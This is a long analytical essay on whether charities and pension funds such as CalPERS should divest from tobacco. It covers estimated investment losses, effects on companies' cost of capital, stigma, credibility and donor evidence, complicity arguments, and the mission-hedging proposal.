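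Jason Perez, a committee member, tried to reverse the exclusion in 2019 and again in March 2021. The second time, only one other member voted with him, according to Chief Investment Officer's *CalPERS Rejects Reinvesting in Tobacco Again*. The staff had told the committee that it could prudently keep or lift the exclusion.

### How to calculate the loss

To estimate how excluding tobacco affected CalPERS's returns, the fund's consultant, Wilshire, compares two simulated portfolios, one with the tobacco companies and one without, and converts the difference in returns into dollars. This calculation is necessary because an investor's ordinary accounts do not show what it would have earned from shares it refused to own. CalPERS's performance reports could not show this either because, as Wilshire noted, the fund had removed tobacco from the index it used to judge its managers.

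Suppose a fund has $1 billion and would normally hold 1.5 percent of it, or $15 million, in tobacco. If tobacco returns 5 percentage points more than the rest of the portfolio, excluding it costs the fund 5 percent of $15 million, or $750,000 a year, and if tobacco returns 5 points less, the fund gains that amount. On the same assumptions, a charity with a $10 million endowment would gain or lose $7,500 a year.

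Wilshire then carries past gains and losses forward at the rate the whole pension fund earned, since CalPERS would have reinvested the missing money. This is reasonable, but it can make the total hard to interpret. If the billion-dollar fund lost $750,000 a year for five years and then gained $750,000 a year for five, the gains and losses would cancel out if simply added together. But carried forward at 7 percent a year, they would leave a loss of about $1.7 million, because the losses came first and had longer to grow.

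The same thing happened at CalPERS. *Tobacco Divestment Analysis* (Foresti, 2016) shows that excluding tobacco earned CalPERS $183 million in 2013. But the cumulative loss rose that year from $2.47 billion to $2.68 billion, because the calculation increased earlier losses by the fund's 16 percent return. In 2008 the exclusion lost money, but the cumulative loss shrank because the fund fell by 27 percent. By June 2016 the yearly losses added up to $2.4 billion, and carrying them forward at the fund's returns raised the total to $3.7 billion.

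Wilshire has since updated the estimate several times. The figures below also draw on Chief Investment Officer's *CalPERS Decision to Divest from Tobacco Is Costly*, CalPERS's *Five-Year Divestment Review* (2021) and Foresti's *Consultant Review of CalPERS Divestments* (2022).

| Period | Estimated effect of excluding tobacco | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 to June 2016 | $3.68 billion loss | Foresti |
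| 2001 to June 2018 | $3.58 billion loss | Chief Investment Officer |
| 2001 to June 2020 | $3.69 billion loss | CalPERS |
| Early 2017 to June 2020 | $856 million gain | CalPERS |
| 2001 to June 2022 | $4.27 billion loss | Foresti |
| Spring 2021 to June 2022 | $188 million loss | Foresti |

The committee members who rejected their staff's advice to buy back in therefore made the fund $856 million over the next three and a half years. Tobacco shares were trading at record prices relative to expected earnings in 2016, so CalPERS would have bought at a bad time. Even so, the cumulative loss from divesting barely changed between 2016 and 2020, mainly because the losses from before 2016 kept growing.

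The start date matters just as much. CalPERS sold after a steep fall in tobacco share prices, which Wilshire's calculation leaves out. Genus, a Canadian investment firm, started its comparison in 1998 and found that portfolios with tobacco did no better over the next 20 years than similar ones without it. Genus had signed the tobacco-free pledge and may have welcomed this result, but its start date is as defensible as Wilshire's. Stanford, which sold in 1998, may have avoided much of the fall that CalPERS suffered.

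Exclusion has become more expensive again since 2021. At CalPERS's November 2025 meeting, Wilshire reported that only one of the fund's four current exclusions had helped its returns since the last review, and the discussion suggests it was firearms. A speaker for California's park districts, who opposed divestment, said the four together had cost more than $5.7 billion since they began. Tobacco probably accounts for most of that, since the other three exclusions had made money up to 2022.

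These sums are large because CalPERS is large. By 2016, the loss had built up to $3.7 billion over more than 15 years. That was 1.2 percent of the fund, or about 0.08 percent a year, almost exactly the rate in the billion-dollar example. The loss still matters to public employers, who have to make up any shortfall in the pension fund.

### Whether shunned shares return more

CalPERS may have been unlucky, but economists have also proposed a reason why an investor who avoids tobacco should expect to earn less. If many investors refuse to own a company, its share price has to fall far enough to attract others. Those buyers get the same profits for a lower price, so they earn a higher return.

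*The Price of Sin* (Hong and Kacperczyk, 2009) examined American alcohol, tobacco and gambling companies. Pension funds and similar institutions owned less of these companies than mutual funds and hedge funds did. Fewer analysts followed them than followed comparable companies, and their shares returned roughly 3 percentage points a year more. The paper attributed the extra return partly to this neglect and partly to the risk of lawsuits. An investor who avoids the shares also avoids the legal risk, so not all of the forgone return is a loss.

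Wilshire's forecasts were less pessimistic. In 2016 it assumed that excluding tobacco was as likely to help CalPERS as to hurt it in any given period, and it expected the exclusion to raise or lower returns by more than $330 million in about one year in five. If Hong and Kacperczyk are right, losses should be somewhat more likely than gains.

Even a 3-point premium would explain only about a quarter of tobacco's 11-point lead over the market between 2002 and 2016. The companies also earned an average of 52 percent a year on their shareholders' capital, compared with less than 13 percent for companies in general. CalPERS sold when investors feared that lawsuits would ruin the industry. Much of its loss probably came from sharing that fear, a mistake that could have cost it money in any industry.

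Tobacco's prospects have since worsened, according to *Evaluating the financial case for investing in, or divesting from, tobacco investments*, a 2024 study of nine of the largest listed tobacco companies by Evans, Sayed and Van Walbeek. Cigarette sales at the seven companies with complete figures fell by about a quarter between 2008 and 2023, and the nine companies' combined revenue fell by 8 percent after inflation. Several companies had made up for lost customers by earning more on each cigarette, but this has become harder since 2016. Japan Tobacco's gross profit per cigarette, for example, fell by 29 percent between 2016 and 2023. Newer products such as heated tobacco had not made up for the decline.

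Shares in all nine companies beat their national stock markets from 2008 to 2016, then did worse than those markets from 2016 to 2023. Altria, which sells Marlboro in the United States, lost about half its value relative to the New York market, even counting dividends.

Evans and colleagues conclude that there may now be a good financial argument for selling. But falling sales do not make a share a bad investment if its price already reflects them. Cigarette sales also fell from 2008 to 2016, when the shares did well. Investors lose money when a company does worse than they expected, and by 2023 they expected much less of tobacco than in 2016. CalPERS's losses since 2021 from not holding tobacco shares are another reason not to assume the shares will do badly. A charity that sells could therefore lose a small amount, and any gain would be luck.

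### What happens to the company when an investor sells

A tobacco company gets money from its shares when it first issues them. When CalPERS later sells those shares on the stock exchange, the buyer pays CalPERS, and the company's cash does not change. In its divestment policy, effective July 2026, CalPERS gives this as a reason for generally refusing to sell in response to campaigns (CalPERS, 2026). It prefers engagement, much as Yale did. Under the policy, the tobacco exclusion can continue after its next review only if the committee votes for it again.

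In 2016 CalPERS staff saw no "discernible impact" of the fund's own sale on the tobacco companies' market value, finances or access to capital. The sale had not visibly damaged the industry, but a small effect would have been impossible to see because tobacco shares had risen so much for other reasons.

Selling can hurt a company by raising its cost of capital, meaning the return it has to offer investors in exchange for new money. For this to happen, so many investors must refuse the shares that the rest have to own more of them than they would like. The remaining investors then want a higher return for taking the extra risk. A standard model of share prices gives the approximate size of this effect:

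extra return = *a* × *v* × *m* × *p* / (1 − *p*)

Here *p* is the proportion of investors' money held by those who refuse to own tobacco shares, *m* is tobacco's share of the stock market, *v* is the variance of tobacco returns that is unrelated to the wider market, and *a* measures how much investors dislike risk.

CalPERS's figures imply that *v* was about 0.019 and *m* about 1.45 percent, and economists often set *a* at around 3. By August 2024, institutions that had signed the tobacco-free pledge managed money equal to about 15.6 percent of the world's professionally managed assets. If all of them had owned tobacco shares and then sold all of them, the companies' cost of capital would have risen by about 0.016 percentage points. A company raising $1 billion by selling new shares would have to earn an extra $160,000 a year to satisfy its investors. If investors with half of all invested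 money refused to own tobacco, the increase would still be less than a tenth of a percentage point. At 90 percent, it would be about three-quarters of a point, which might lead a company to cancel some projects.

Berk and van Binsbergen (2021) reached a similar conclusion in *The Impact of Impact Investing*. They calculated that ethical investors were too few to affect companies' decisions by refusing to own their shares, and they could not detect a change in the cost of capital when companies gained or lost a reputation for good conduct. They recommended keeping the shares and voting them. That advice doesn't suit tobacco well. Even CalPERS's staff, who generally favored engagement, did not think they could persuade a tobacco company to give up most of its business.

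The campaign against South Africa was a larger test of whether divestment hurts companies, because many more institutions took part and governments joined in. In *The Effect of Socially Activist Investment Policies on the Financial Markets*, Teoh, Welch and Wazzan (1999) looked for changes in share prices around the main events of the boycott. They found little visible effect on companies that did business in South Africa or on the country's own financial markets. Studies of this kind can miss changes that are gradual or that investors expected. But a serious threat to these companies should have had some visible effect on their share prices.

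When a company's shares earn a higher return because investors shun them, the company faces a higher cost of capital. Opponents of divestment often complain that it costs investors a lot and does nothing to the company, but those complaints conflict if the loss comes from shunning. If all of Hong and Kacperczyk's 3 points came from shunning, ethical investors would be imposing a serious cost on tobacco companies. If Berk and van Binsbergen are right, both the cost to the company and the return that ethical investors should expect to give up are tiny. The calculation above supports Berk and van Binsbergen and suggests that most of what CalPERS lost had nothing to do with other investors shunning tobacco.

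Tobacco companies would be hard to hurt through divestment even if it raised their cost of capital. They generate about twice as much spare cash per dollar of sales as the average company, so they seldom need to sell new shares. A young company that depends on new investors would be more vulnerable.

Lenders may have more influence than shareholders, because refusing a loan directly denies a company money. CalPERS's 2021 review listed banks' reluctance to lend as a financial problem for coal companies. The tobacco-free pledge covers loans and insurance as well as shares. A charity that owns a few shares and makes no loans can't apply this pressure.

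### Stigma and law

Many advocates of divestment accept that selling shares does little financial damage to tobacco companies. They think it works by making the industry less respectable. Stanton Glantz, a tobacco researcher at the University of California, San Francisco, told CalPERS that decisions like its own help to "denormalize" the industry over time, which discourages young people from starting to smoke. When a respected institution publicly refuses to own tobacco shares, politicians might also become less willing to defend the companies, which would make it easier to pass taxes and restrictions that reduce smoking.

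Taxes and restrictions have probably reduced tobacco use. In 2007, 44 countries had at least one of the World Health Organization's recommended tobacco policies in full, such as high taxes or smoke-free public places, and by 2023, 151 did. The proportion of people aged 15 and over who use tobacco fell from 29.3 percent in 2005 to 21.7 percent in 2020. Evans and colleagues link this decline to the new policies, and the companies' falling sales fit that explanation.

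It is much less clear that divestment helped bring about the policies. CalPERS's staff pointed out that smoking in the United States had been falling fairly steadily since the 1960s, long before anyone sold tobacco shares in protest. In November 2016, Californians voted to add $2 to the tax on a pack of cigarettes, when their state pension fund still had half a billion dollars invested in tobacco.

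Stigma and law may also cause divestment. Berret and colleagues found that signatories of the tobacco-free pledge most often cited international standards and the risk to their own reputations as reasons for excluding industries. These investors were partly reacting to a stigma that already existed. CalPERS first sold because it feared lawsuits. Each sale could still add to the stigma and encourage the next investor to sell, but that would make it very hard to measure the effect of any one sale.

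The advocates' best evidence is how Philip Morris behaved. It wrote a six-page response to divestment proposals, paid for a study of the subject, and sent people to argue with Johns Hopkins and Yale. The company had little reason to do this if it thought a sale would only replace one shareholder with another. It presumably feared the publicity, and it knew better than outsiders how its reputation affected its dealings with politicians. But companies sometimes spend money on threats that aren't real, and Philip Morris's fears don't show that divestment changed any law.

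After the 2016 vote, the anti-smoking group Truth Initiative argued in *California state pension fund extends tobacco divestment* that smoking costs California far more than CalPERS lost by excluding tobacco. That comparison is relevant only if the exclusion reduces smoking, though the reduction wouldn't have to be large, especially for a small charity. A charity that gives up $7,500 a year could justify the loss if its announcement helped even slightly to pass a cigarette tax, but nobody has shown how often that happens.

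## Does profiting from a harm damage the credibility of those who fight it?

A charity that sells its tobacco shares probably won't hurt the tobacco companies, but it may still want to protect its own reputation. Alan Blum warned in 1981 that people would think the AMA was no longer acting in the public interest, and campaigners have made similar warnings ever since, usually without explaining how the damage happens. The credibility argument needs four premises:

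1. People find out about the holding.
2. They conclude that the organization has a motive to go easy on the industry, or that it doesn't mean what it says.
3. They discount its statements or stop supporting it.
4. This costs the organization more than it gains by keeping the shares.

### How people find out

In December 2013 the BBC program Panorama revealed that Comic Relief, a British charity that raises money through comedy broadcasts, had invested in tobacco, arms and alcohol companies. According to Civil Society's *Comic Relief coverage highlights charities' investment dilemmas*, the charity's £97 million portfolio in 2009 included £3 million in three tobacco companies and £630,000 in the arms maker BAE Systems. The charity held these shares through pooled funds.

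Most people never look up the declared interests of those who advise them, and those who do have trouble finding them. McCartney, Metsis and colleagues (2023), in *'You feel like you've been duped'*, asked volunteers to search for the declared interests of 13 British health professionals who advise the public. Of the 297 people who agreed to try, 61 found a suitable declaration and five found all the information available. Most participants worked or were training in healthcare, so the general public would probably do worse.

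An endowment can be even harder to search, because a charity may name its pooled funds without listing the companies in them. *Global Health Philanthropy and Institutional Relationships* (Stuckler, Basu and McKee, 2011) traced the investments of five large American foundations that fund health work. All the information was public, but compiling it took considerable time and effort.

After the Panorama program, Civil Society's *Do other charity investors risk getting the Comic Relief treatment?* warned charities with similar investments that "sooner or later someone will notice". That is too strong for a small charity that no reporter has heard of, but one reporter is enough to expose a charity, and the risk accumulates. A charity with a 3 percent chance of exposure each year has about a 46 percent chance over 20 years. Famous charities are the most likely to be exposed and have the most credibility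 to lose.

An organization might damage its credibility less if it discloses its shares before someone else does. McCartney and colleagues also asked people how far they would trust a surgeon who recommended a particular artificial joint. When the surgeon declared no interests, 95 percent trusted them at least moderately. This fell to 79 percent if the surgeon declared a sponsored trip to a conference, and to 54 percent for a patent and shares in the manufacturer. It was 22 percent if the surgeon declared nothing and the patient later discovered that the surgeon was a paid consultant to the company. The study didn't randomize these scenarios, and the hidden interest was different from the declared ones, so secrecy may not explain the whole drop. One participant did blame the secrecy, saying that the discovery makes you feel "duped".

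### Bias, suspicion and hypocrisy

People who complain about a charity's tobacco shares may mean that the shares bias its judgment, that outsiders can reasonably suspect bias, or only that the charity is hypocritical. Each complaint needs different evidence, and selling the shares answers some better than others.

A small holding gives a charity almost no motive to go easy on the industry. Suppose a charity with a $100 million endowment, 1 percent of it in tobacco, campaigns for a tax that would cut the value of tobacco shares by a tenth. If the tax passes, the charity loses $100,000, or 0.1 percent of its endowment, which is less than the stock market often moves in a day. The expected loss from campaigning is much smaller, because the charity's campaign is unlikely to decide whether the tax passes. The staff who work on the campaign also earn the same salary whether or not it passes.

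Some foundations have enough at stake to affect their judgment. Stuckler and colleagues reported that the W. K. Kellogg Foundation held $4.1 billion of stock in Kellogg, the maker of cereals and snacks. The foundation's total assets in 2008 were about $7.6 billion. If a campaign against sugary cereals cut the share price by a tenth, the foundation would lose $410 million. Stuckler and colleagues traced such holdings but could not tell whether the investments had changed any decision. A large holding can also give a foundation a financial reason to do its job. The Robert Wood Johnson Foundation, a leading opponent of smoking, held more than $800 million of stock in Johnson & Johnson, which sells products that help people quit.

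Outsiders can reasonably suspect an organization of bias even when it has none, because they don't know how large its holding is or who in the organization thinks about it. Roll Back Malaria, a partnership of health agencies and donors, recognizes in its conflict-of-interest rules that an appearance of impropriety can undermine confidence even if nobody has done anything improper. AI safety funders with stakes in AI companies face the same suspicion. A charity with a 1 percent holding could answer much of it by publishing the figure, but the Kellogg Foundation's larger figure would only confirm it.

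The charge of hypocrisy depends very little on the size of the holding. Comic Relief's BAE shares made up about 0.6 percent of its portfolio, or 0.26 percent by the larger total used in The Independent's *Comic Relief scandal*. The newspaper still called them embarrassing, because the charity had spent £5.5 million that same year helping people affected by conflict. It thought the tobacco shares were worse, since Comic Relief also supported a tuberculosis charity that calculated smoking might cause more than a fifth of cases. Cartoonists also ridiculed the AMA's tobacco holding, which was about 1 percent of its retirement plan.

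Panorama's allegation about Save the Children was different. BBC News reported evidence suggesting that the charity had censored criticism of energy companies to avoid upsetting its corporate partners. Save the Children and Comic Relief both denied wrongdoing. If the allegation was true, Save the Children's judgment was biased. To anyone relying on what it said about energy, that matters more than Comic Relief's shares, which contradicted the charity's work but gave it little reason to change that work.

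Studies of climate researchers suggest that hypocrisy can damage credibility without any financial motive. In two large online surveys, *Statements about climate researchers' carbon footprints affect their credibility* found that people rated a researcher who advised them to save energy as more credible, and were more inclined to save energy themselves, if the researcher used less energy at home. According to Behavioral Scientist's *No One's Perfect*, participants cared more about the researcher's home energy use than about flying, though flying adds much more to a researcher's emissions. Audiences may likewise react to a small tobacco holding because it is easy to understand.

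Selling the shares removes the bias completely if they were its only cause. But a university that sells its shares and keeps its tobacco grants may still have a reason to be careful about criticizing the industry. Stuckler and colleagues suggest a blind trust as another remedy, so that the foundation's leaders don't know what it owns. That might protect their judgment, but a cancer charity could still be embarrassed by a news report that its blind trust owned cigarette shares.

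To end suspicion, the organization also has to convince people that it has sold the shares and won't buy them back, which Derek Bok's first letter about Harvard's holdings failed to do. A sale is least effective against a charge of hypocrisy, because it ends the contradiction but doesn't change the fact that the organization once owned the shares. A sale that follows a scandal also looks forced, so the best time to sell is before anyone asks about the shares.

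### Experiments on disclosed interests

The best-known experiment is about research funding. In 2012 Aaron Kesselheim of Harvard Medical School and his colleagues sent American internists summaries of invented trials of three invented drugs. According to The Incidental Economist's *How physicians use financial conflicts of interest disclosures*, each of the 269 doctors who took part read three summaries, which varied at random in how rigorous the trial was and whether its funder was the National Institutes of Health (NIH), a large drug company or unstated.

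The odds that a doctor would prescribe the drug were 52 percent as high after a company-funded trial as after an NIH-funded one, according to American Medical News (2012). In terms of probability, if 60 percent of doctors would have prescribed the drug after the NIH trial, about 44 percent would have done so after the company's trial. MDedge reports that company funding lowered the odds by 32 percent compared with trials that named no funder. Reducing a trial's rigor from medium to low lowered them by 36 percent. The doctors discounted rigorous company-funded trials as much as poor ones.

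In *Knowledge of ghostwriting and financial conflicts-of-interest reduces the perceived credibility*, Lacasse and Leo (2011) gave hospital clinicians one of two accounts of a fictional antidepressant study. Clinicians who read that the lead investigator had several conflicts of interest rated the study 31 percent less credible.

Later trials gave less clear results. In 2014, *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts* found no evidence that such disclosures had a large effect on general practitioners' confidence in a trial's conclusions. Many psychiatrists are suspicious of the drug industry, but in 2019, *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes* found that Dutch psychiatrists thought a trial just as reliable when they knew a company had paid for it. They were more critical of trials that reported a positive result. Doctors therefore don't always discount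 research when they learn of a financial interest, and the large effect Kesselheim found may not apply to other doctors.

The closest evidence on shareholding comes from a survey of more than 3,600 people with diabetes or asthma, described in Duke Health's *Knowing Doctor's Financial Interests Doesn't Deter Clinical Trial Participants*. Participants read about a hypothetical trial with one of five financial disclosures. Nearly 30 percent were unwilling to join when the lead researcher owned equity and could gain or lose money depending on the result, compared with 25 percent when the disclosure said only that the researcher might benefit financially and 20 percent when a company was paying for the study. Equity owned by the research institution did not significantly affect people's willingness to join.

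This last result counts against the credibility argument, because a charity's endowment is more like the institution's equity than the researcher's. Patients seem to have worried about individuals getting rich, which makes sense if they were thinking about bias. But a hospital that tests a company's drug isn't campaigning against the company, so owning its shares doesn't make the hospital a hypocrite. A cancer charity could lose more credibility by owning tobacco shares.

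The size of the financial stake also matters more in research on financial conflicts than it did for Comic Relief. *Perceived conflict of interest in health science partnerships* reviews the few earlier experiments and reports that people trust researchers less as the stake grows.

Publicity about financial interests can also reduce trust outside of experiments. A federal law required drug and device companies to report their payments to American doctors, and the government published the data. *US Nationwide Disclosure of Industry Payments and Public Trust in Physicians* compared people in the states where this was new with people in Massachusetts, Minnesota and Vermont, which already had disclosure laws. In the newly covered states, trust in one's own doctor fell by 0.56 points relative to the other three, a drop of less than 3 percent from an average of 20.5. McCartney and colleagues cite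 research finding that only 3 percent of Americans knew whether their own doctor took industry money, so the drop probably came from news about doctors in general. A scandal at one charity might similarly reduce trust in others.

*The impacts of expertise, conflict, and scientific literacy on trust and belief* (2025) tested a situation closer to that of a campaigning charity, in which someone disputes a scientist's claim. Participants trusted the scientist slightly more if the person disagreeing had a vested interest (an average rating of 6.32 instead of 6.05). Whether that person had relevant expertise mattered more than twice as much. Only participants who knew a fair amount about science reacted to the vested interest, so it may still matter for a charity that mostly needs to persuade officials and specialists.

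The most useful test of the credibility argument would be an experiment that gives people the same warning about smoking from the same charity, tells a random subset that the charity owns tobacco shares, and compares how many in each group believe the warning. Nobody seems to have run one. Varying the size of the holding would show whether people were reacting to possible bias or to hypocrisy. Until someone does this, the case for the third premise rests on evidence about doctors, patients and climate researchers, whose situations only partly resemble the charity's.

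### Whether donors leave

The evidence about donors is more direct, and English law treats losing them as an indirect conflict. UKSIF's *'Bad' investments put charity donations at risk* (2017) reports a YouGov poll of 2,128 British adults, in which 77 percent said they would be unlikely to give to a charity whose investments ran contrary to its mission. eJewishPhilanthropy's *Charities and Transparency on Investments* describes another survey, in which 78 percent said they would think worse of such a charity. UKSIF represents firms that sell sustainable investments, so it had an interest in the answer. The question is also hard to answer any other way, since few people will tell a pollster that they don't mind a charity working against itself.

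People seem less concerned when asked about investments that do good. Civil Society's *Charities' sustainability becoming less of a donation draw, survey suggests* (2026) reports on a survey of over 4,000 adults conducted for Cancer Research UK in December 2025. Asked about charities that "invest funds in environmental sustainability", 36 percent said this would make them keener to give, down from 45 percent in a similar survey two years earlier. Among supporters of each large charity in the survey, the most common answer was that it would make no difference. However, views on good investments don't necessarily predict views on cigarette investments, and some respondents may have taken "invest" to mean ordinary spending.

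Donors' behavior after the Comic Relief scandal is more informative than either poll. The charity's next appeal, Sport Relief 2014, raised £71.8 million, up from £68 million in 2012, according to Civil Society's *Comic Relief's investment review cost it millions* (2015). If anything like 77 percent of donors had stayed away, it would have raised far less. The appeal might have raised more without the scandal, but its totals also vary for other reasons. Even before the Panorama program, the charity's Red Nose Day raised £8 million less in 2013 than in 2011, according to Civil Society's *Comic Relief to launch new investment policy*. Comic Relief had also promised within weeks of the program to withdraw from the funds that caused concern, so the appeal can't show what donors would have done if the charity had kept the shares.

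The sale was expensive because the shares were in pooled funds. Comic Relief had to sell more than half its portfolio to get rid of a few companies. It kept more than £70 million in cash while it reviewed its policy, and its investment income fell by £2 million in a year. The sale also raised £3.9 million less than the investments' value in the previous accounts, though ordinary market movement may explain some of the difference. A charity that moved to a screened fund before any scandal would avoid most of these costs.

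Whether the fourth premise holds depends on such costs. Suppose Comic Relief has a 3 percent chance of exposure each year, which would cost it a tenth of a £70 million appeal. The expected loss is £210,000 a year. If its £3 million of tobacco shares earned five percentage points more than their replacements, selling them would cost only £150,000 a year, so it should sell. But a broad ethical screen could cost much more. In Blue and Green Tomorrow's *Comic Relief has nothing to hide ahead of BBC unethical investment investigation*, the charity said that putting £50 million into ethical indices would have cost it about £10 million over ten years. That is about £1 million a year, so protecting donations would not by itself justify the switch.

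This arithmetic leaves out much of what a health charity stands to lose. Its accounts don't show when a minister ignores its advice on cigarette taxes or a patient keeps smoking. An organization whose main work is giving advice could therefore have good reason to sell its shares even if donors never noticed them.

### Objections to the credibility argument

The truth of a warning doesn't depend on who gives it. Cigarettes cause lung cancer even if the charity that says so owns shares in Philip Morris. Kesselheim and his colleagues took a similar view of their own results, saying that a trial's rigor, "not its funding disclosure", should mainly determine its credibility (quoted in Petrie-Flom Center, 2012). In *Physicians much less willing to prescribe drugs tested in pharmaceutical-industry funded trials* (Blue, 2012), their co-author Christopher Robertson warned that patients suffer when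 doctors are slow to adopt good drugs. Three of the study's nine authors had reported payments from drug companies or their trade association. The Incidental Economist pointed this out "for irony's sake" but did not think it made the study less credible.

The objection works for evidence that readers can check for themselves, but they often can't. A company may withhold data, leave bad results unpublished or hire a ghostwriter, and the published article may show no sign of it. Doctors who distrust company trials may be allowing for this, and NEJM's *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (2012) praised them for their doubts. A charity can likewise publish a sound report on smoking while keeping quiet about a policy that would hurt its investments. If it owns a lot of tobacco shares, that is a reason to wonder why it kept quiet about the policy, but not to doubt the report. Hypocrisy alone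 is also a poor reason to doubt the report, but people may discount a hypocrite's advice anyway, which could make it harder for the charity to persuade them.

Owning tobacco shares might even make a charity more believable, because when it calls for higher cigarette taxes it is arguing against its own financial interest. *Trends in US public confidence in science and opportunities for progress* reports that in 2023, 70 percent of Americans thought scientists would not publish a finding that went against the interests of the organization running the study. Someone who speaks against their own interest should therefore stand out. McCartney and colleagues describe an experiment in which disclosing a doctor's financial interest increased trust, because the doctor was advising against a test that would have earned them a fee.

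A charity is unlikely to get the same benefit from a small holding. The doctor visibly gave up a fee, whereas a charity with 1 percent of its endowment in tobacco risks only a tenth of a percent of the endowment. That loss is too small to impress anyone, but the holding is enough to attract press coverage. Listeners may also wonder whether the charity would have asked for a higher tax if it had owned no shares. An organization with a very large stake that campaigned hard against its own industry would be more convincing.

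The last objection is that almost no endowment is free of conflict. Stuckler and colleagues found that the Ford Foundation owned shares in the tobacco company Lorillard, and that the Kellogg and Rockefeller foundations had tobacco holdings through funds. The Gates Foundation refused to own tobacco stocks but held more than 15 million shares in Coca-Cola and 9.4 million in McDonald's. Paul Danos, the business school dean who argued with C. Everett Koop about Dartmouth's shares, asked in The Dartmouth, "Where are you going to draw that line?" He thought whatever people said about tobacco applied equally to alcohol. Koop answered that tobacco is bad for everyone who uses it, while only a few people abuse alcohol.

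A charity can accept the credibility argument without settling that dispute. Its credibility is mainly at risk on the subjects it speaks about, so a lung charity can sell its tobacco shares and keep its shares in brewers. Deciding what to exclude is harder for a charity with broad purposes, but Comic Relief did it. It compared controversial industries with its aims, its grants and public opinion, and chose to exclude makers of arms and tobacco and companies whose main business was making alcohol. Its reviewers had advised "only a small number of absolute prohibitions" to avoid narrowing its choice of investments too much (Comic Relief, 2014).

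### The complicity argument and the secret holding

The complicity argument starts from the idea, as Blum and Daynard describe it, that investing is not "value neutral". Cigarettes kill many of the people who use them as intended, and a shareholder receives part of the profit from selling them. If it is wrong to choose to profit from serious harm to other people, and the shareholder could easily invest in something else, then it is wrong to keep the shares, regardless of how audiences or donors react. A charity that fights smoking has even less excuse than other investors because it knows exactly what the harm is.

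The complicity argument doesn't require a shareholder to cause any deaths, so it already allows for an objection an economist might raise, that the company would sell as many cigarettes without a small shareholder. Suppose a factory poisons a river and offers a yearly payment to a doctor in the next town, asking nothing in return. The payment doesn't add to the poison, but most people would think less of the doctor for taking it. They might disagree about how much less, and the complicity argument has no way to measure this. A few dollars of tobacco profit in an index fund does not seem as bad as a large holding that a board chose deliberately.

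Selling tobacco shares doesn't fully separate the owner from the profits. The buyer pays a price based on the profits that investors expect cigarettes to earn, so the seller collects the value of those future profits in advance. Someone who took the complicity argument strictly would give away at least the gain on the shares. But after selling, a health charity no longer benefits if people smoke more than investors expected, which is probably what matters most for an organization trying to reduce smoking.

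If a cancer charity owned tobacco shares that no outsider would ever discover, nobody could suspect it or call it a hypocrite, and no donor would leave over them. But if its director knew about a large holding, the charity could still go easy on the industry, and it would deserve less trust even though people trusted it as much as before. If the holding were small, or if only an outside fund manager knew about it, the complicity argument would give the only reason to sell, though a board that didn't know about the shares would be less to blame for keeping them.

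Many people will feel that the secret shares are wrong, perhaps because of the secrecy. A charity that hides its investments deceives its donors, which is wrong whatever the investments are. A fairer test is to imagine that the charity lists the shares in its accounts but nobody ever reads that page. Trustees who would still want to sell accept the complicity argument, and the rest were worried only about the charity's reputation.

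The Civil Society writer who warned charities about public exposure also thought it a shame to rely on that warning, and said they should invest ethically "because it's right". A board that agrees has to check what its pooled funds hold even when it is confident that no reporter will. It may still decide that avoiding a tiny holding isn't worth the fees of a screened fund, but it can't keep the holding on the grounds that nobody will publicize it.

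## The proposal to own harmful companies and spend the profits against them

Brigitte Roth Tran, an economist at the US Federal Reserve, has argued that some charities should consider buying more tobacco shares. Under this strategy, which she calls mission hedging, a charity buys shares in a harmful industry so that it has more money when the harm grows. However, a cancer charity that worries about its reputation has good reason to sell its tobacco shares.

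Hillebrandt (2018), in *A generalized strategy of mission hedging*, explained the idea on a forum for effective altruists, people who try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. In one example, donors who care about global health could buy shares in tobacco companies and give the profits to groups that lobby for tobacco control. If the companies do better than expected, the lobbyists get more money when there is more smoking to fight. If the companies do badly, the donors lose money but also need less of it.

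Roth Tran compares this strategy to insurance. *Mission insurance* (2019), an American Economic Association interview with her, uses the example of a tobacco company that gets advertising laws weakened. Its share price rises, and an anti-smoking foundation that owns the shares can spend the gain on fighting back. If the company goes out of business, the foundation has achieved its aim and doesn't need the money it lost.

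### When a charity should hold more

Roth Tran's *Divest, Disregard, or Double Down?* (2017) presented the first formal model of this decision. Foundations usually either divest from companies they object to or put a "firewall" between their investments and grants, choosing shares without regard to what the companies do. Roth Tran argues that both policies overlook whether a company's profits rise when the foundation needs more money.

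On her model, a charity should hold more of a share than its return alone would justify if the return tends to be high when an extra pound does the most good. Let *V* be the good that an extra pound does, *r*₁ the return on tobacco shares and *r*₂ the return on whatever the charity would own instead. Moving a little money into tobacco increases the expected good if

E[*V*] × (E[*r*₁] − E[*r*₂]) + Cov(*V*, *r*₁ − *r*₂) > 0

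E means the average over all possible futures, weighted by likelihood. The first part of the formula is the ordinary comparison of expected returns. The second part, the covariance, is positive if tobacco beats the alternative mainly in futures where money is more valuable to the charity. If both investments have the same expected return, the first part is zero and only the covariance matters.

Investors normally diversify to get rid of risks that affect only one company or industry. A lung cancer charity might want some of that risk, because a change in smoking rates affects both its work and the tobacco companies but has little effect on the rest of the stock market.

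The model depends on money doing more good when smoking increases. Roth Tran's explanation is that some campaigns persuade a fixed fraction of smokers to quit, so the same campaign helps more people when there are more smokers. In other fields, each additional bit of damage may be worse than the one before. For example, losing the last piece of a species' habitat is far worse than losing the first.

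### A charity with £100

Suppose a charity has £100 to invest for a year. Tobacco shares return 40 percent in a boom and lose 20 percent in a slump, and the two are equally likely. A safe asset returns 10 percent either way. Both investments therefore have an expected return of 10 percent, and a charity that cared only about money would choose the safe one.

Now suppose each pound does three units of good in a boom, when more people smoke, and one unit in a slump. The shares would be worth £140 in a boom and do 420 units of good, or £80 in a slump and do 80 units, for an average of 250. The safe asset would be worth £110 in either case and do 330 units or 110, for an average of 220. The difference of 30 units comes entirely from the covariance.

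| Good done by each pound | Tobacco shares | Safe asset |
|---|---|---|
| 3 units in a boom, 1 in a slump | 250 | 220 |
| 2 units in both | 220 | 220 |
| 1 unit in a boom, 3 in a slump | 190 | 220 |

If money does the most good when tobacco companies are in a slump, owning their shares is worse than not owning them by as much as it was better in the earlier case, because the charity has less money when it could achieve the most. A charity that misjudges when its money does the most good would do better to own no tobacco shares.

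Even in the favorable case, a charity can easily lose the gain. If owning the shares damaged its credibility and made its work 12 percent less effective, the 250 units would fall to 220, which is no better than if it had bought the safe asset.

*When to diversify?*, another essay from the effective altruists' forum, measures the benefit as an equivalent extra return. It multiplies three numbers: how much the investment's return varies, how much the good done per pound varies (relative to its average), and the correlation between them. In the favorable case these are 30 percent, 50 percent and 1, which gives 15 percentage points, so the tobacco shares could return 15 points less than the safe asset on average and still do as much good.

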